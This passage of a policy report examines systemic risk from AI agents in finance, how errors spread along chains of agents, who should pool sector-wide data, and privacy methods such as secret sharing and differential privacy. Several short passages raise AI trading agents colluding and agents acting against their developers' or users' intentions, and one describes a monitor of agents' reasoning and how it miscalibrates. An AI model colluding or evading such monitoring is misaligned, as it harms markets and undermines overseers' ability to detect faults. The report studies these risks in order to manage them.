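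Simulations are useful for comparing remedies before they are needed. Breeden said officials were considering circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In the example with ten funds, halting trading after a fall of 8% would prevent seven of the ten sales if the agents sold one after another. But those seven agents might all sell as soon as trading resumed, which a simulation could also test.

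Agents can herd without coordinating. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports a separate concern from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents could collude. A simulation would need its own test for collusion, because colluding agents may trade differently from one another.

### How an error spreads along a chain of agents

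An error can also pass from one agent to another. If an agent that looks up policies gives a claims agent the wrong limit, the claims agent may propose the wrong payment, and a third agent may send it. Every agent can keep running normally while this happens, so people may not notice the error as they would a supplier failure that stops the agents depending on it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a model of this process for a single financial institution. Each agent is a point on a graph, and an arrow runs from one agent to another that uses its output. The model then works in three steps:

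1. Each agent takes a test of its behaviour, and the system marks those that don't pass as failed.
2. The system follows the arrows from each failed agent and blocks every agent it reaches, however many steps away.
3. Each agent gets a severity score, which starts from its own level of risk and adds 15 points for every failed agent upstream and five for every blocked one.

Some agents work in loops, for example when one corrects another's draft and sends it back. The model represents each round as a new point on the graph, up to a set number of rounds.

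Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the model on an invented institution with 17 agents and 15 links. When they made the trade execution agent fail, the model blocked six others, including one that raises alerts when trading limits are breached, and left ten running.

This result shows that the software follows its own rules, not that errors spread this way in practice. The rules count every agent downstream of a failure as affected, but a real agent might notice that a policy limit looks wrong, or not use the faulty figure at all. If each agent passed on half the errors it received, only a quarter would get through two agents in a row. Finding the real proportion would require putting deliberate errors into realistic chains of agents and counting how many got through.

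The model also includes a monitor that checks for changes in an agent's written reasoning. Software turns the reasoning into a list of numbers and compares the average of recent runs with the average of approved ones. In the simulation, the monitor flagged all seven failed or blocked agents and none of the other ten. But the simulation used artificial numbers and no language model, and Narayanan and Nagaraj had altered the reasoning data of all seven agents. So it doesn't show that one agent's failure changes how the next one reasons.

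Narayanan and Nagaraj compared 100 recent runs with 500 approved ones. When they set the alarm threshold by comparing two halves of the approved runs, the monitor wrongly flagged about 90% of the most important healthy agents, because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 runs removed the problem. An insurer that compares one week's claims with the previous year's could make the same mistake.

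The rest of the framework is a proposal, including its risk weights and its rule that an agent can't run unless the inventory lists it as validated.

A supervisor could extend Narayanan and Nagaraj's graph to include arrows between organisations, but it would also need to add the suppliers they share, because the graph links agents only to other agents. In their simulation, three other important agents keep running after the trading agent fails. If a faulty model update had caused that failure and all four agents used the same model, the other three could have the same fault, but the graph would not show it.

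Some of the proposed safeguards could cause many agents to stop at once. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its underlying model changes, until it passes its tests again, with no exceptions for more important agents. This is sensible for one institution, but if 32 of the 40 insurers used Model A and all followed this rule, a routine update would stop 32 claims agents on the same day, even if the new version was fine. Staggering the update, or letting insurers keep the old version while they test the new one, would avoid this.

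### The Financial Policy Committee's judgement

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. The Bank said the evidence in April suggested that financial firms hadn't adopted advanced AI, including agents, in a way that would present systemic risk. The Committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly" (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026), and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

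By November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more concerned. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of agents. The Committee judged that developments in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and were connecting firms more deeply through common technologies and providers. It cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how one provider can disrupt many firms at once.

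It expects the risk of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions to increase as they take on more complex tasks with less human involvement. It also expects freely downloadable models to help attackers find weaknesses that firms and suppliers share, which would make correlated disruption more likely. The same capabilities could help firms find and fix those weaknesses first.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but is concerned that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended. For example, if many savers' agents moved money to whichever bank paid the most interest, a small rate change could drain deposits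 from a sound bank within hours. The bank might have no agents of its own, so a survey of banks' deployments wouldn't reveal the danger.

The Committee based its conclusions on expert judgement, and its record contains no estimate of how often different firms' agents fail together. The Committee calls for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also says the regime for critical third parties would only partly address some of the risks from frontier AI. From 18 March 2027, new reporting rules will show the authorities more clearly which important suppliers firms share.

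## Deciding who should hold the sector-wide view

Dependency and permission maps, incident comparisons and joint tests all require a body that holds the combined information and can query it. Critics doubt that a sector needs such a body, and supporters disagree about who it should be.

### Whether a central holder is warranted

Reid and colleagues argue that some failures are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, and that voluntary coalitions can't close all the gaps. They make no policy recommendations, but participants at a Canadian workshop in October 2025 did. More than 50 experts from firms, authorities and universities took part, according to *FIFAI II*, an account by Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI. The participants wanted someone to identify the suppliers critical to the whole financial system and set up ways of coordinating quickly when one fails. They also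 suggested that supervisors use AI to map firms' links to suppliers in real time.

Current use gives some support to waiting. The FSB found in 2025 that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently made limited use of it for critical functions. A year later, only 2% of firms in the UK survey had broadly autonomous agents. But a sector can depend on one supplier even if its agents have little autonomy, because an agent that only drafts letters still stops working when its model goes down. Arranging for someone to hold the sector-wide view can also take years. US regulators proposed a common record of share trading in 2010 and didn't approve the plan for it until 2016.

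Some regulators prefer to rely on existing rules. UK authorities plan to work with banks on recovering from AI-enabled attacks rather than add requirements, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Many authorities also learn something about AI from their general monitoring of suppliers and operational incidents, but the FSB warns that AI-specific problems can be hard to pick out from this information. Adding the model, its version and the connector to existing supplier registers would help a lot, but somebody would still have to combine the registers.

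Reporting also takes time that firms could spend fixing their systems. Participants at the Canadian workshop could choose two actions that would most strengthen resilience against supplier failures. About 52% chose legislation covering AI suppliers, and only 4%, about two people, chose compulsory incident reporting. Firms may prefer duties for their suppliers to duties for themselves, but OSFI doesn't separate firms' votes from regulators'. A common holder could reduce firms' reporting work if several authorities accepted one filing and stopped sending their own questionnaires.

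Surveillance is a more serious objection. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over many of people's activities, information about the agents may reveal as much as information about their users, and governments or companies could abuse it. They add that a handful of companies dominate the supply of computing power, so monitoring all their customers would mean monitoring much of society. They would limit data collection according to how risky the agents' activities are.

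A map of models, connectors and permissions is fairly easy to defend because it describes firms' systems and not their customers. A live feed of every insurer's activity logs is much harder to defend. Large model and cloud providers already handle many firms' data, so power would still be concentrated without a public holder. The case is therefore good for a holder that collects the main inventory fields and reports of serious failures, but weak for one that watches every agent continuously.

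### What supervisors ask now

In October 2026, supervisors were asking banks several kinds of questions, according to Khaleej Times. In the US, the questions came from the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators.

| Supervisors | What they ask banks | Use in a sector-wide view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US | Whether they use Chinese-developed technology | Shows exposure to one country |
| US | What limits apply to agents, who approves their actions and whether the bank can audit their decisions | Shows each bank's controls, if banks answer in a common form |
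| US | How they would shut autonomous systems down | Helps in planning for many agents stopping at once |
| Euro zone | Where they and their suppliers use AI, and which dependencies matter most | Supplies links for a dependency graph |
| UK | Whether they could recover on systems independent of their main ones | Fills in the fallback field |

Only the euro-zone question is directly about the links between firms and suppliers. One source said that significant gaps remained at some firms. The US regulators were asking banks of all sizes, partly in conversation, and had not yet told them what to do. A supervisor can learn a lot about one bank from a conversation but can't easily combine the answers from hundreds of banks.

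Most AI suppliers operate outside financial regulation, and OSFI says this limits what authorities can learn about how likely a failure is and what effects it would have. Even the UK and EU lists of critical suppliers include no company that mainly develops AI models, so supervisors mostly have to ask banks about these developers.

Little of this information gets back to the firms. Just over half of the supervisors that collect data on AI publish combined findings, according to the FSB, and the rest publish nothing. No equivalent questions for hospitals or energy companies are publicly known.

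### Sharing centres

Some industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where companies exchange warnings, mostly about cyberattacks. In May 2026, AT&T, Verizon and six other US communications companies formed one, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026).

A centre specifically for AI has been slower to appear. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, asked three government bodies to establish an AI-ISAC. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said talks were continuing and he didn't know when they would finish. A private organisation in Florida had already launched its own AI-ISAC, announced in EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information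 Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). The information technology industry's centre would prefer to use the existing bodies, as the title of IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* shows. Companies already know and trust those centres, but a warning about a model used by both banks and hospitals would have to pass between several of them.

The US government has a scheme for one kind of shared weakness. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, through which AI companies, cybersecurity companies and operators of essential services coordinate their work on software vulnerabilities. Engineers from industry and government check the vulnerabilities, decide which are most urgent and fix them. The scheme also includes developers of open-source AI models, according to *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity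 Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026). It could help to repair a faulty connector, but it doesn't record which firms' agents use that connector, and collecting reports of misread dates would fall outside its purpose.

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI), a US industry group, has wider aims. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has been recruiting companies to join it and develop a shared understanding of how they use AI and its risks, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. On 25 November, the group announced that chief executives from six more sectors, including healthcare, had joined its nearly 50 member companies. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* lists identifying shared vulnerabilities and understanding critical dependencies among the group's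 purposes. The announcement describes a forum that publishes guidance, not one that keeps a register of members' agents.

A body run by its members may also be reluctant to publish findings that could lead to stricter rules for them. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that JPMorgan helped found the ACI and is among the companies that want more say in AI policy.

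Companies share less information if they fear lawsuits. A 2015 US law gives them some legal protection when they share details of cyber threats, but it was close to expiring in November 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that a US task force was then discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

CISA would be an obvious partner. In July it set up councils for sharing information with operators of essential services (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). But the White House left CISA out of its AI task force, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with those operators as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

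### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Access to data | Legal power | Competence | Independence | Firms' incentive to disclose | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and cloud providers | Detailed data on their own services, little on harm | Contracts only | Strong on technology | Weak, because their own products may be at fault | Mixed; firms want faults fixed but guard their data | Many sectors and countries, but only their customers |
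| Industry sharing body | Whatever members volunteer | None | Strong on threats | Limited by members' interests | Good if reports stay confidential | Usually one sector |
| Sector regulator | Firms' records, but often not suppliers' | Strong over firms | Strong on the sector, mixed on agents | Fairly strong | Weak, because it can punish them | One sector, one country |
| National AI or security body | Model tests and threat intelligence | Often none over firms | Strong on models and attacks | Depends on the government | Mixed | Many sectors, one country |
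| Independent statistical body | Survey answers | Can often require answers | Strong on data, weak on agents | Strong | Good if it can't share answers with enforcers | Many sectors, one country |
| Cyber and liability insurers | Customers' applications and claims | Contracts only | Strong on estimating losses | Weak, because they sell the cover | Weak, because premiums may rise | Many sectors and countries |
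| International body | Whatever national members pass on | Usually none | Broad | Fairly strong | Indirect | Many countries |

Model providers could start soonest because they already have the data. They also have the clearest conflict of interest, since a provider that found a fault in its own model would have to decide how quickly to tell customers who might leave. Their data would still be valuable to another organization that held the sector-wide view.

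Cyber and liability insurers have a strong reason to look for suppliers that their customers share, because they can lose heavily when many customers fail together. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some policies. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company but not an agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

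For example, suppose an insurer covers 40 firms for £10 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of an agent failure that costs the full amount. The insurer's average loss is £4 million a year whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the insurer has less than a one in a thousand chance of losing £40 million or more in a year. If one shared fault causes them all, it has a 1% chance of losing £400 million.

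An insurer might keep its map of shared suppliers private, though, because the map would help it set better prices than its competitors. Customers may also hide near misses if reporting them raises their premiums.

The international and national candidates are better at coordinating than at collecting data. The FSB can encourage countries to use the same definitions, but its charter makes its decisions non-binding. In the US, the standards agency NIST runs an AI consortium that began with more than 280 organisations. One of the consortium's groups is writing standard templates for documenting AI systems and tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The body that holds the sector-wide view could adopt those templates even if NIST never saw a firm's records.

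A sector regulator can make every firm answer, but it is also the body firms least want to admit mistakes to. The most promising arrangement is probably for the regulator to require firms to report, a separate non-profit to keep and analyse the records, and a national body to pass warnings about shared suppliers to other sectors.

### Aviation's pooled data

US aviation has divided the work in this way since 2007, though most contributions are voluntary. The regulator, the FAA, sponsors a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which is operated by MITRE, a non-profit company. Airlines contribute flight recorder data and safety reports from their staff, and MITRE combines these with air traffic data. By 2021, the programme's members were about 40 airlines that operated nearly all US airline flights.

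The programme's rules prevent the FAA from using the data airlines contribute to punish them. Government and industry representatives decide together what to study. In return for contributing, an airline can compare its own record with the combined figures, but it can't look up a named competitor.

Terrain warnings show the benefit of pooling data. If a few of an airline's crews get cockpit warnings near the same mountain, the airline may conclude that those crews need more training. If the pooled data show that crews from many airlines get warnings there, the route is a more likely cause, and the FAA can change it.

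It is hard to say how many accidents the programme has prevented. Fatal airline accidents in the US had already become much rarer before it began, thanks to better aircraft, equipment and training.

Having data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, either. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had the data to detect this pattern before the collision.

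Insurers may also be less willing than airlines to share information. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying with any airline, so airlines have a common interest in preventing crashes. But an insurer might gain customers when a competitor's AI claims agent fails.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, responded by proposing the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central record of orders and trades. FINRA (2026), the body that oversees US brokers, told the SEC that CAT is essential to regulatory oversight and market integrity.

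Critics dispute that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was ever necessary. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, points out that regulators reconstructed the Flash Crash from data they already had. They published their findings on 30 September 2010, almost five months later. That may be soon enough to write new rules, but it would be far too slow to warn insurers about a faulty model. CAT also wouldn't have filled every gap in the data, because it covers shares and options but not the futures contracts that played a central part in the crash.

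CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that the SEC estimated annual operating costs of about $55.8 million in 2016, but that actual costs had passed $248 million by 2025 because trading and message volumes had grown so much. Savings, some of them from collecting and keeping less data, brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In March, the SEC (2026) allowed the operators to delete all data older than three years and approved a spending cap for future changes.

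*Letting the CAT in*, by the US law firm Katten, describes how 29 owners, the stock exchanges and FINRA, ran the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) together. A 2023 SEC order let them pass all their costs on to brokers while they kept control of the budget. A federal appeals court struck down the order in July 2025, partly for that reason, as Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* explains. The ruling left the system running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

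The SEC then approved a two-year funding model that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the two brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The dispute continues. In May 2026, *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry and Coleman, 2026) supported a new challenge in the same court by a trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities.

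Privacy and legal authority have been just as contentious. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal campaign group, objects that CAT puts details of every investor's trades into a central database that Congress never authorised, according to National Law Review's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order*. Industry groups also challenged CAT's constitutionality in a class action, which a judge paused in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the system, according to Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*. The SEC has since ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to CAT. If regulators didn't need that information, they could have avoided part of the dispute by never collecting it.

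On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, had asked for this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, where it complained of insular decision-making and large cost overruns. Only authorised regulatory staff could use the data, and only for regulatory purposes.

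The change would make one public body answerable for the budget, and Congress could refuse to fund it. It would also give the records directly to the body that enforces the rules. That makes sense for CAT because its purpose is partly to catch misconduct and brokers must report to it. A holder that wants firms to report near misses voluntarily needs more distance from enforcement.

### Rules for a sector of forty insurers

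Suppose the regulator of the forty insurers in the earlier examples appoints a non-profit operator to hold the sector-wide view, and must decide which contributions to make compulsory. A fault in a connector affects six insurers, and the operator needs reports from at least three of them to recognise a pattern. If all forty insurers have to report, the operator gets six reports. If twenty join voluntarily, and joining has nothing to do with who has the fault, there is a 67% chance that they include at least three of the six. If only ten join, the chance falls to 15%.

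Still, mandatory reporting can't make people candid about errors that only they know about. It works best for facts that somebody else can check, such as suppliers, model versions, permissions and failures that harmed customers. Reporting near misses could stay voluntary.

#### What contributors get back

The regulator could encourage voluntary reports by giving contributors something in return. Suppose contributing costs each insurer £20,000 a year, and each contributor's reports save £2,000 for every insurer that receives the results. If all forty insurers contribute, each saves £80,000, a net gain of £60,000. But if the operator sends the results to everyone, an insurer that stops contributing avoids the £20,000 cost and loses only the £2,000 benefit from its own reports, so each insurer has a reason to stop.

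If only contributors get the results, an insurer gains by joining once ten others have joined, because the eleventh spends £20,000 and gets £22,000 of benefit. Before then, no insurer gains by joining, so the regulator may need to cover the early costs. The operator should still send urgent warnings to every insurer, since withholding one would harm the customers of those that didn't contribute. It can reserve detailed comparisons, such as an insurer's error rate against the sector's, for contributors.

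#### Separating analysis from enforcement

The operator shouldn't give voluntary reports to the regulator's enforcement staff. If an insurer reported the 31 misread claims, the regulator couldn't use that report to fine the insurer. The protection should not cover deliberate wrongdoing or let an insurer avoid compensating customers. The regulator could still investigate using evidence from other sources, because otherwise an insurer could make itself immune by reporting first.

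#### Who may query the records

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how detailed the information is and how many records each party can access. In this sector, the limits might be:

| Who asks | What they can see | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Yearly totals | The operator removes figures that could identify a firm |
| An insurer | Its own records, comparisons with the sector and warnings about components it uses | It contributes, except for urgent warnings |
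| Regulator's analysts | Suppliers' names and records without insurers' names | The operator logs each query |
| Regulator's supervisors | Named insurers' records | A written reason and an independent adjudicator's approval |
| Enforcement staff | Nothing from voluntary reports | They use their ordinary powers |

Suppose three insurers report misread dates on a Monday, and all three use the 3 June version of Model A. The operator finds 32 insurers with that version, warns them the same day and tells them how to check their claims. It tells the regulator that the possible fault affects 32 insurers, which handle half the sector's claims, but doesn't name them. By Wednesday, some insurers have found wrong payments. The regulator asks for the names of those that haven't replied to the warning, and the adjudicator agrees. If the adjudicator needed a week to decide, protecting the insurers' names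 would cost customers money, so the rules should include a same-day procedure.

The operator should send the national body a version of the warning that names the model but no insurers. A hospital that uses Model A to schedule appointments could then check its own dates. The operator might also need agreements to share warnings with its counterparts abroad, because an insurer's foreign branch may see the fault first.

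The regulator could get information from vendors it can't oversee by requiring all forty insurers to include the same clause in new contracts. The clause would oblige vendors to name the model they use and report updates. A vendor can easily refuse one small insurer, but refusing all forty would mean losing the whole sector.

#### Paying for the operator and checking its work

CAT's history suggests settling the budget early. If the operator expects to spend £2 million a year, an equal split among the forty insurers is £50,000 each. If its costs grew as much as CAT's did, each insurer's share would rise to about £222,000, which a small insurer might not be able to afford. The regulator could set fees according to the number of claims each insurer handles, and require a public decision before the operator exceeds its budget. Critics of CAT also complain that exchange groups have too much influence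 because each exchange has its own vote. A group that owns eight of the insurers should therefore have only one vote on the operator's board.

The records would also be valuable to attackers, because the permission map shows which suppliers' credentials open the most systems. The operator needs to know that a credential exists and what it can change, but it should never store the credential itself. It can answer some questions using technical methods that leave the raw data with the firms.

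An outside auditor, whom neither the operator nor the insurers choose, should check a sample of queries against their written reasons and publish the number of refusals. It should also test whether the operator finds patterns, for example by adding invented incidents with a common cause to a copy of the records. Reagan National is a good reason to also check what happens after the operator finds a pattern. For each serious pattern, the auditor should publish when the operator found it, whom it told and what they did. If the operator has found nothing after three years that the insurers didn't already know, the regulator should consider closing it.

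## Protecting the data while combining it

A non-profit operator that held the records of forty insurers would be a more attractive target than any single insurer. How well it can protect the records depends on what they contain and whether it needs to hold them.

### What is sensitive, and to whom

Activity logs can contain whatever customers have sent to an agent. A claims agent's log might include a description of a claimant's injuries, her bank details and photographs of her home. The log also shows how staff work. If it records which handler approved each payment and how long each approval took, the employer could use a log kept for safety to rank its employees.

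Insurers will also want to hide their suppliers' identities, claim volumes and error rates from competitors. An insurer whose agent makes twice as many mistakes as the average has good reason to keep that private.

The dependency and permission maps contain little personal data, but they would help an attacker choose a target, such as an insurer that has never tested a fallback. Removing customers' names from the records protects the customers but doesn't make the maps less useful to an attacker.

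### The 2024 break-in at a US security database

US chemical plants used the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), an online system run by the cybersecurity agency CISA, to tell the government which dangerous chemicals they held and how they guarded them. In January 2024 an intruder got into a remote-access device connected to the system.

CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says the intruder installed a program for running commands on the device and used it several times over two days. The data at risk included the amounts of chemicals at each site, assessments of the sites' vulnerabilities, and security plans that could describe locks, alarms and cyber defences. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data.

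A notice to Congress, which US senator Grassley (2025) attached to a letter to CISA, is less reassuring. It says CISA had such limited visibility into the "antiquated" system that it couldn't rule out access or theft with a high degree of confidence. The system held personal data on 506,191 people whom the government had vetted for access to restricted areas. CISA had encrypted this data. It found copies of the encryption keys in the same system, but said the intruder would not have been able to see them.

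CISA took the system offline on 26 January, as soon as it discovered the problem. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2024) reports that officials acknowledged the break-in to journalists from March, but CISA's (2024) letter to the plants is dated 20 June, almost five months after the discovery. CISA had no contact details for the people it had vetted, so it had to ask the plants to warn them. If an operator took five months to tell forty insurers that a map of their credentials might have leaked, the insurers could leave vulnerable connections open all that time.

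Some of the exposure was avoidable. The programme that required the data expired in July 2023, as Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* (2024) notes, but the data was still there six months later. An operator should set a deletion date for each kind of record, store encryption keys away from the data, and keep a separate log of who reads what, so it can tell insurers what an intruder saw.

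But even a careful operator can be breached. Four days before the break-in began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same make of device, and it says it quickly followed its own order. It is safer for an operator to hold only the data it needs.

### Matching the method to the question

An operator can combine firms' data in several ways that reveal less than a full set of records.

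| Method | A question it suits | What the operator receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds and delayed publication | Which models did insurers use last year? | Full records |
| Queries sent to the data | Did agents misread more dates after the June update? | Each firm's summary results |
| Computation on secret shares | How many agents rely on one provider in total? | Only the total |
| Differential privacy | Roughly what share of 400 firms use a certain connector? | Usually full records, but it publishes only approximate figures |

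With a threshold, the operator publishes a figure only if it covers enough firms, perhaps five. This is easy to apply, but readers can sometimes work out the missing figures. If the operator reports that 26 of the 40 insurers use Model A and 12 use Model B, and hides the rest, readers can subtract to find that two use something else. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges this problem in Anthropic's own data releases, but counts it as a privacy harm only if it leads to a more serious disclosure.

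Delaying publication makes figures less useful to competitors, since last year's claim volumes are a poor guide to this year's prices. It does less to hide an insurer's weak points, because the insurer may keep the same connector for years. A delayed warning is useless, so the operator needs to send warnings separately to the insurers affected.

### Sending the question to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the safety of medicines through a system called Sentinel, in which health insurers and hospital groups keep their own records, arranged in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends them all the same program. Each organisation runs it on its own computers and returns summary results, usually counts, which the centre combines.

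After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. It used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors had probably been quicker to report problems with a new drug. In 2014, a larger FDA study that adjusted for differences between patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and gut, a difference the earlier, simpler comparison had missed.

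The forty insurers could use this approach to check whether a model update on 3 June caused their agents to misread dates. The operator would send each insurer a program that counts the claims handled and the dates misread before and after the update, and each insurer would return the four counts. The operator would then know how many claims the agents handled, which most incident reports leave out, without seeing the claims themselves.

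The insurers would first need logs in a common format and staff who could run the program. They should also read the program before running it, because a badly written one can extract far more data than its author needs. If an insurer has only one or two misread claims, even a count could help someone identify a customer, so the program should withhold very small counts.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

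Firms may be unwilling to give an operator even a summary figure. With secret sharing, each firm splits its number into random-looking pieces, called shares, which are meaningless until somebody combines them.

Suppose Firms A, B and C run 12, 30 and 8 agents on the same provider's model. They agree to do all their sums modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. Firm A picks two shares at random, 71 and 85, then chooses a third, 56, so that the three add up to 212, which leaves a remainder of 12, its number of agents. It keeps the first share and privately sends one each to B and C. The other firms do the same.

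| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's 12 agents | 71 | 85 | 56 | 12 |
| B's 30 agents | 44 | 9 | 77 | 30 |
| C's 8 agents | 63 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total that each firm publishes** | 78 | 32 | 40 | **50** |

Each firm adds up the shares it holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 150, and subtracting 100 leaves 50, the correct total. The only share Firm B has seen from A is 85, which would have been just as likely if A had 90 agents instead of 12.

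Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, proposed a version of this for banks, in which each pair of banks exchanges random numbers that cancel out in the final sum. They demonstrated it on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The demonstration showed that the arithmetic works, but because the loan figures were already public, it didn't test whether banks would agree to take part. They expected the method to be very fast even with several thousand participants.

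Companies have since used a related method on confidential data. In a pilot that Lo and others at MIT published in 2020, six large companies encrypted records of their cyber defences and losses. A system called SCRAM calculated how many of the companies had adopted each of 171 security measures, and linked the losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. No company had to show its records to the others or to MIT.

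The total can still reveal information about individual firms. Firm A can subtract its own 12 agents from the total of 50 and learn that B and C have 38 between them. If B and C share their numbers with each other, they can work out A's exactly. Abbe and colleagues' guarantee assumes that participants follow the rules and don't collude.

Publishing a second statistic can reveal much more. Abbe and colleagues note that two secure sums are enough to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which here would measure how unevenly the provider's agents are spread across the three firms. The firms would add up their agent counts and then the squares of those counts, giving an index of 1,108 ÷ 50² = 0.44. But by subtracting its own figures, Firm A could work out that the other two counts add up to 38 and their squares to 964. Only 30 and 8 fit, so A would know both counts, though not which firm had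 which. With forty firms, there would be too many possible answers for this calculation to be useful.

### Adding noise to published figures

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one firm from a published result. The operator adds random noise, and a privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), determines how much. For any possible result,

P(result with the firm's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

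and the same has to hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. If ε is 0.5, one firm's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that an insurer used a faulty connector could become at most about 62% sure after seeing the published count.

Adding or removing one firm changes a count of firms by at most one. The usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 1 ÷ ε. For an ε of 0.5, the scale is 2. The noisy count then differs from the true count by an average of two firms, and 95% of the time by no more than six.

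| Firms in the sector | True number using the connector | Range containing 95% of published counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 120 | 114 to 126 |
| 40 | 12 | 6 to 18 |
| 5 | 2 | −4 to 8 |

This is accurate enough for most purposes with 400 firms, but with only five, about 30% of the published counts would be below zero or above five. With the forty insurers, the operator could tell whether a connector was rare or nearly universal, but might easily miss a rise from 12 users to 16.

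Publishing the count repeatedly also weakens privacy, because readers can average out the noise. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so an operator that published every week with an ε of 0.5 would reach a total of 26 in a year, which guarantees almost no privacy. Publishing only once or twice a year, or adding much more noise each time, would protect the data better.

### Summarising what people ask AI systems to do

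Conversations are harder to protect than counts, because a private detail can appear anywhere in the text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its model, Claude, without analysts having to read their conversations. It works in stages:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
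2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations and found that it put 94% of them into the right one of 20 broad categories. For conversations on harmful topics, the figure was 84%. Even with 94% accuracy, Clio could misstate how common a rare use is. If a category had 1% of conversations, and the errors from the other categories were spread evenly, Clio would report about 1.25%, a quarter more than the true share.

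To measure leakage, they used a language model to check 5,000 real conversations for private information. It found some in about 10% of the conversations at the start, in about 1.5% after the first stage, and in none of the final summaries. The grader was right 98% of the time on a separate test set, but it might overlook the same details as the models that wrote the summaries because it is also a language model.

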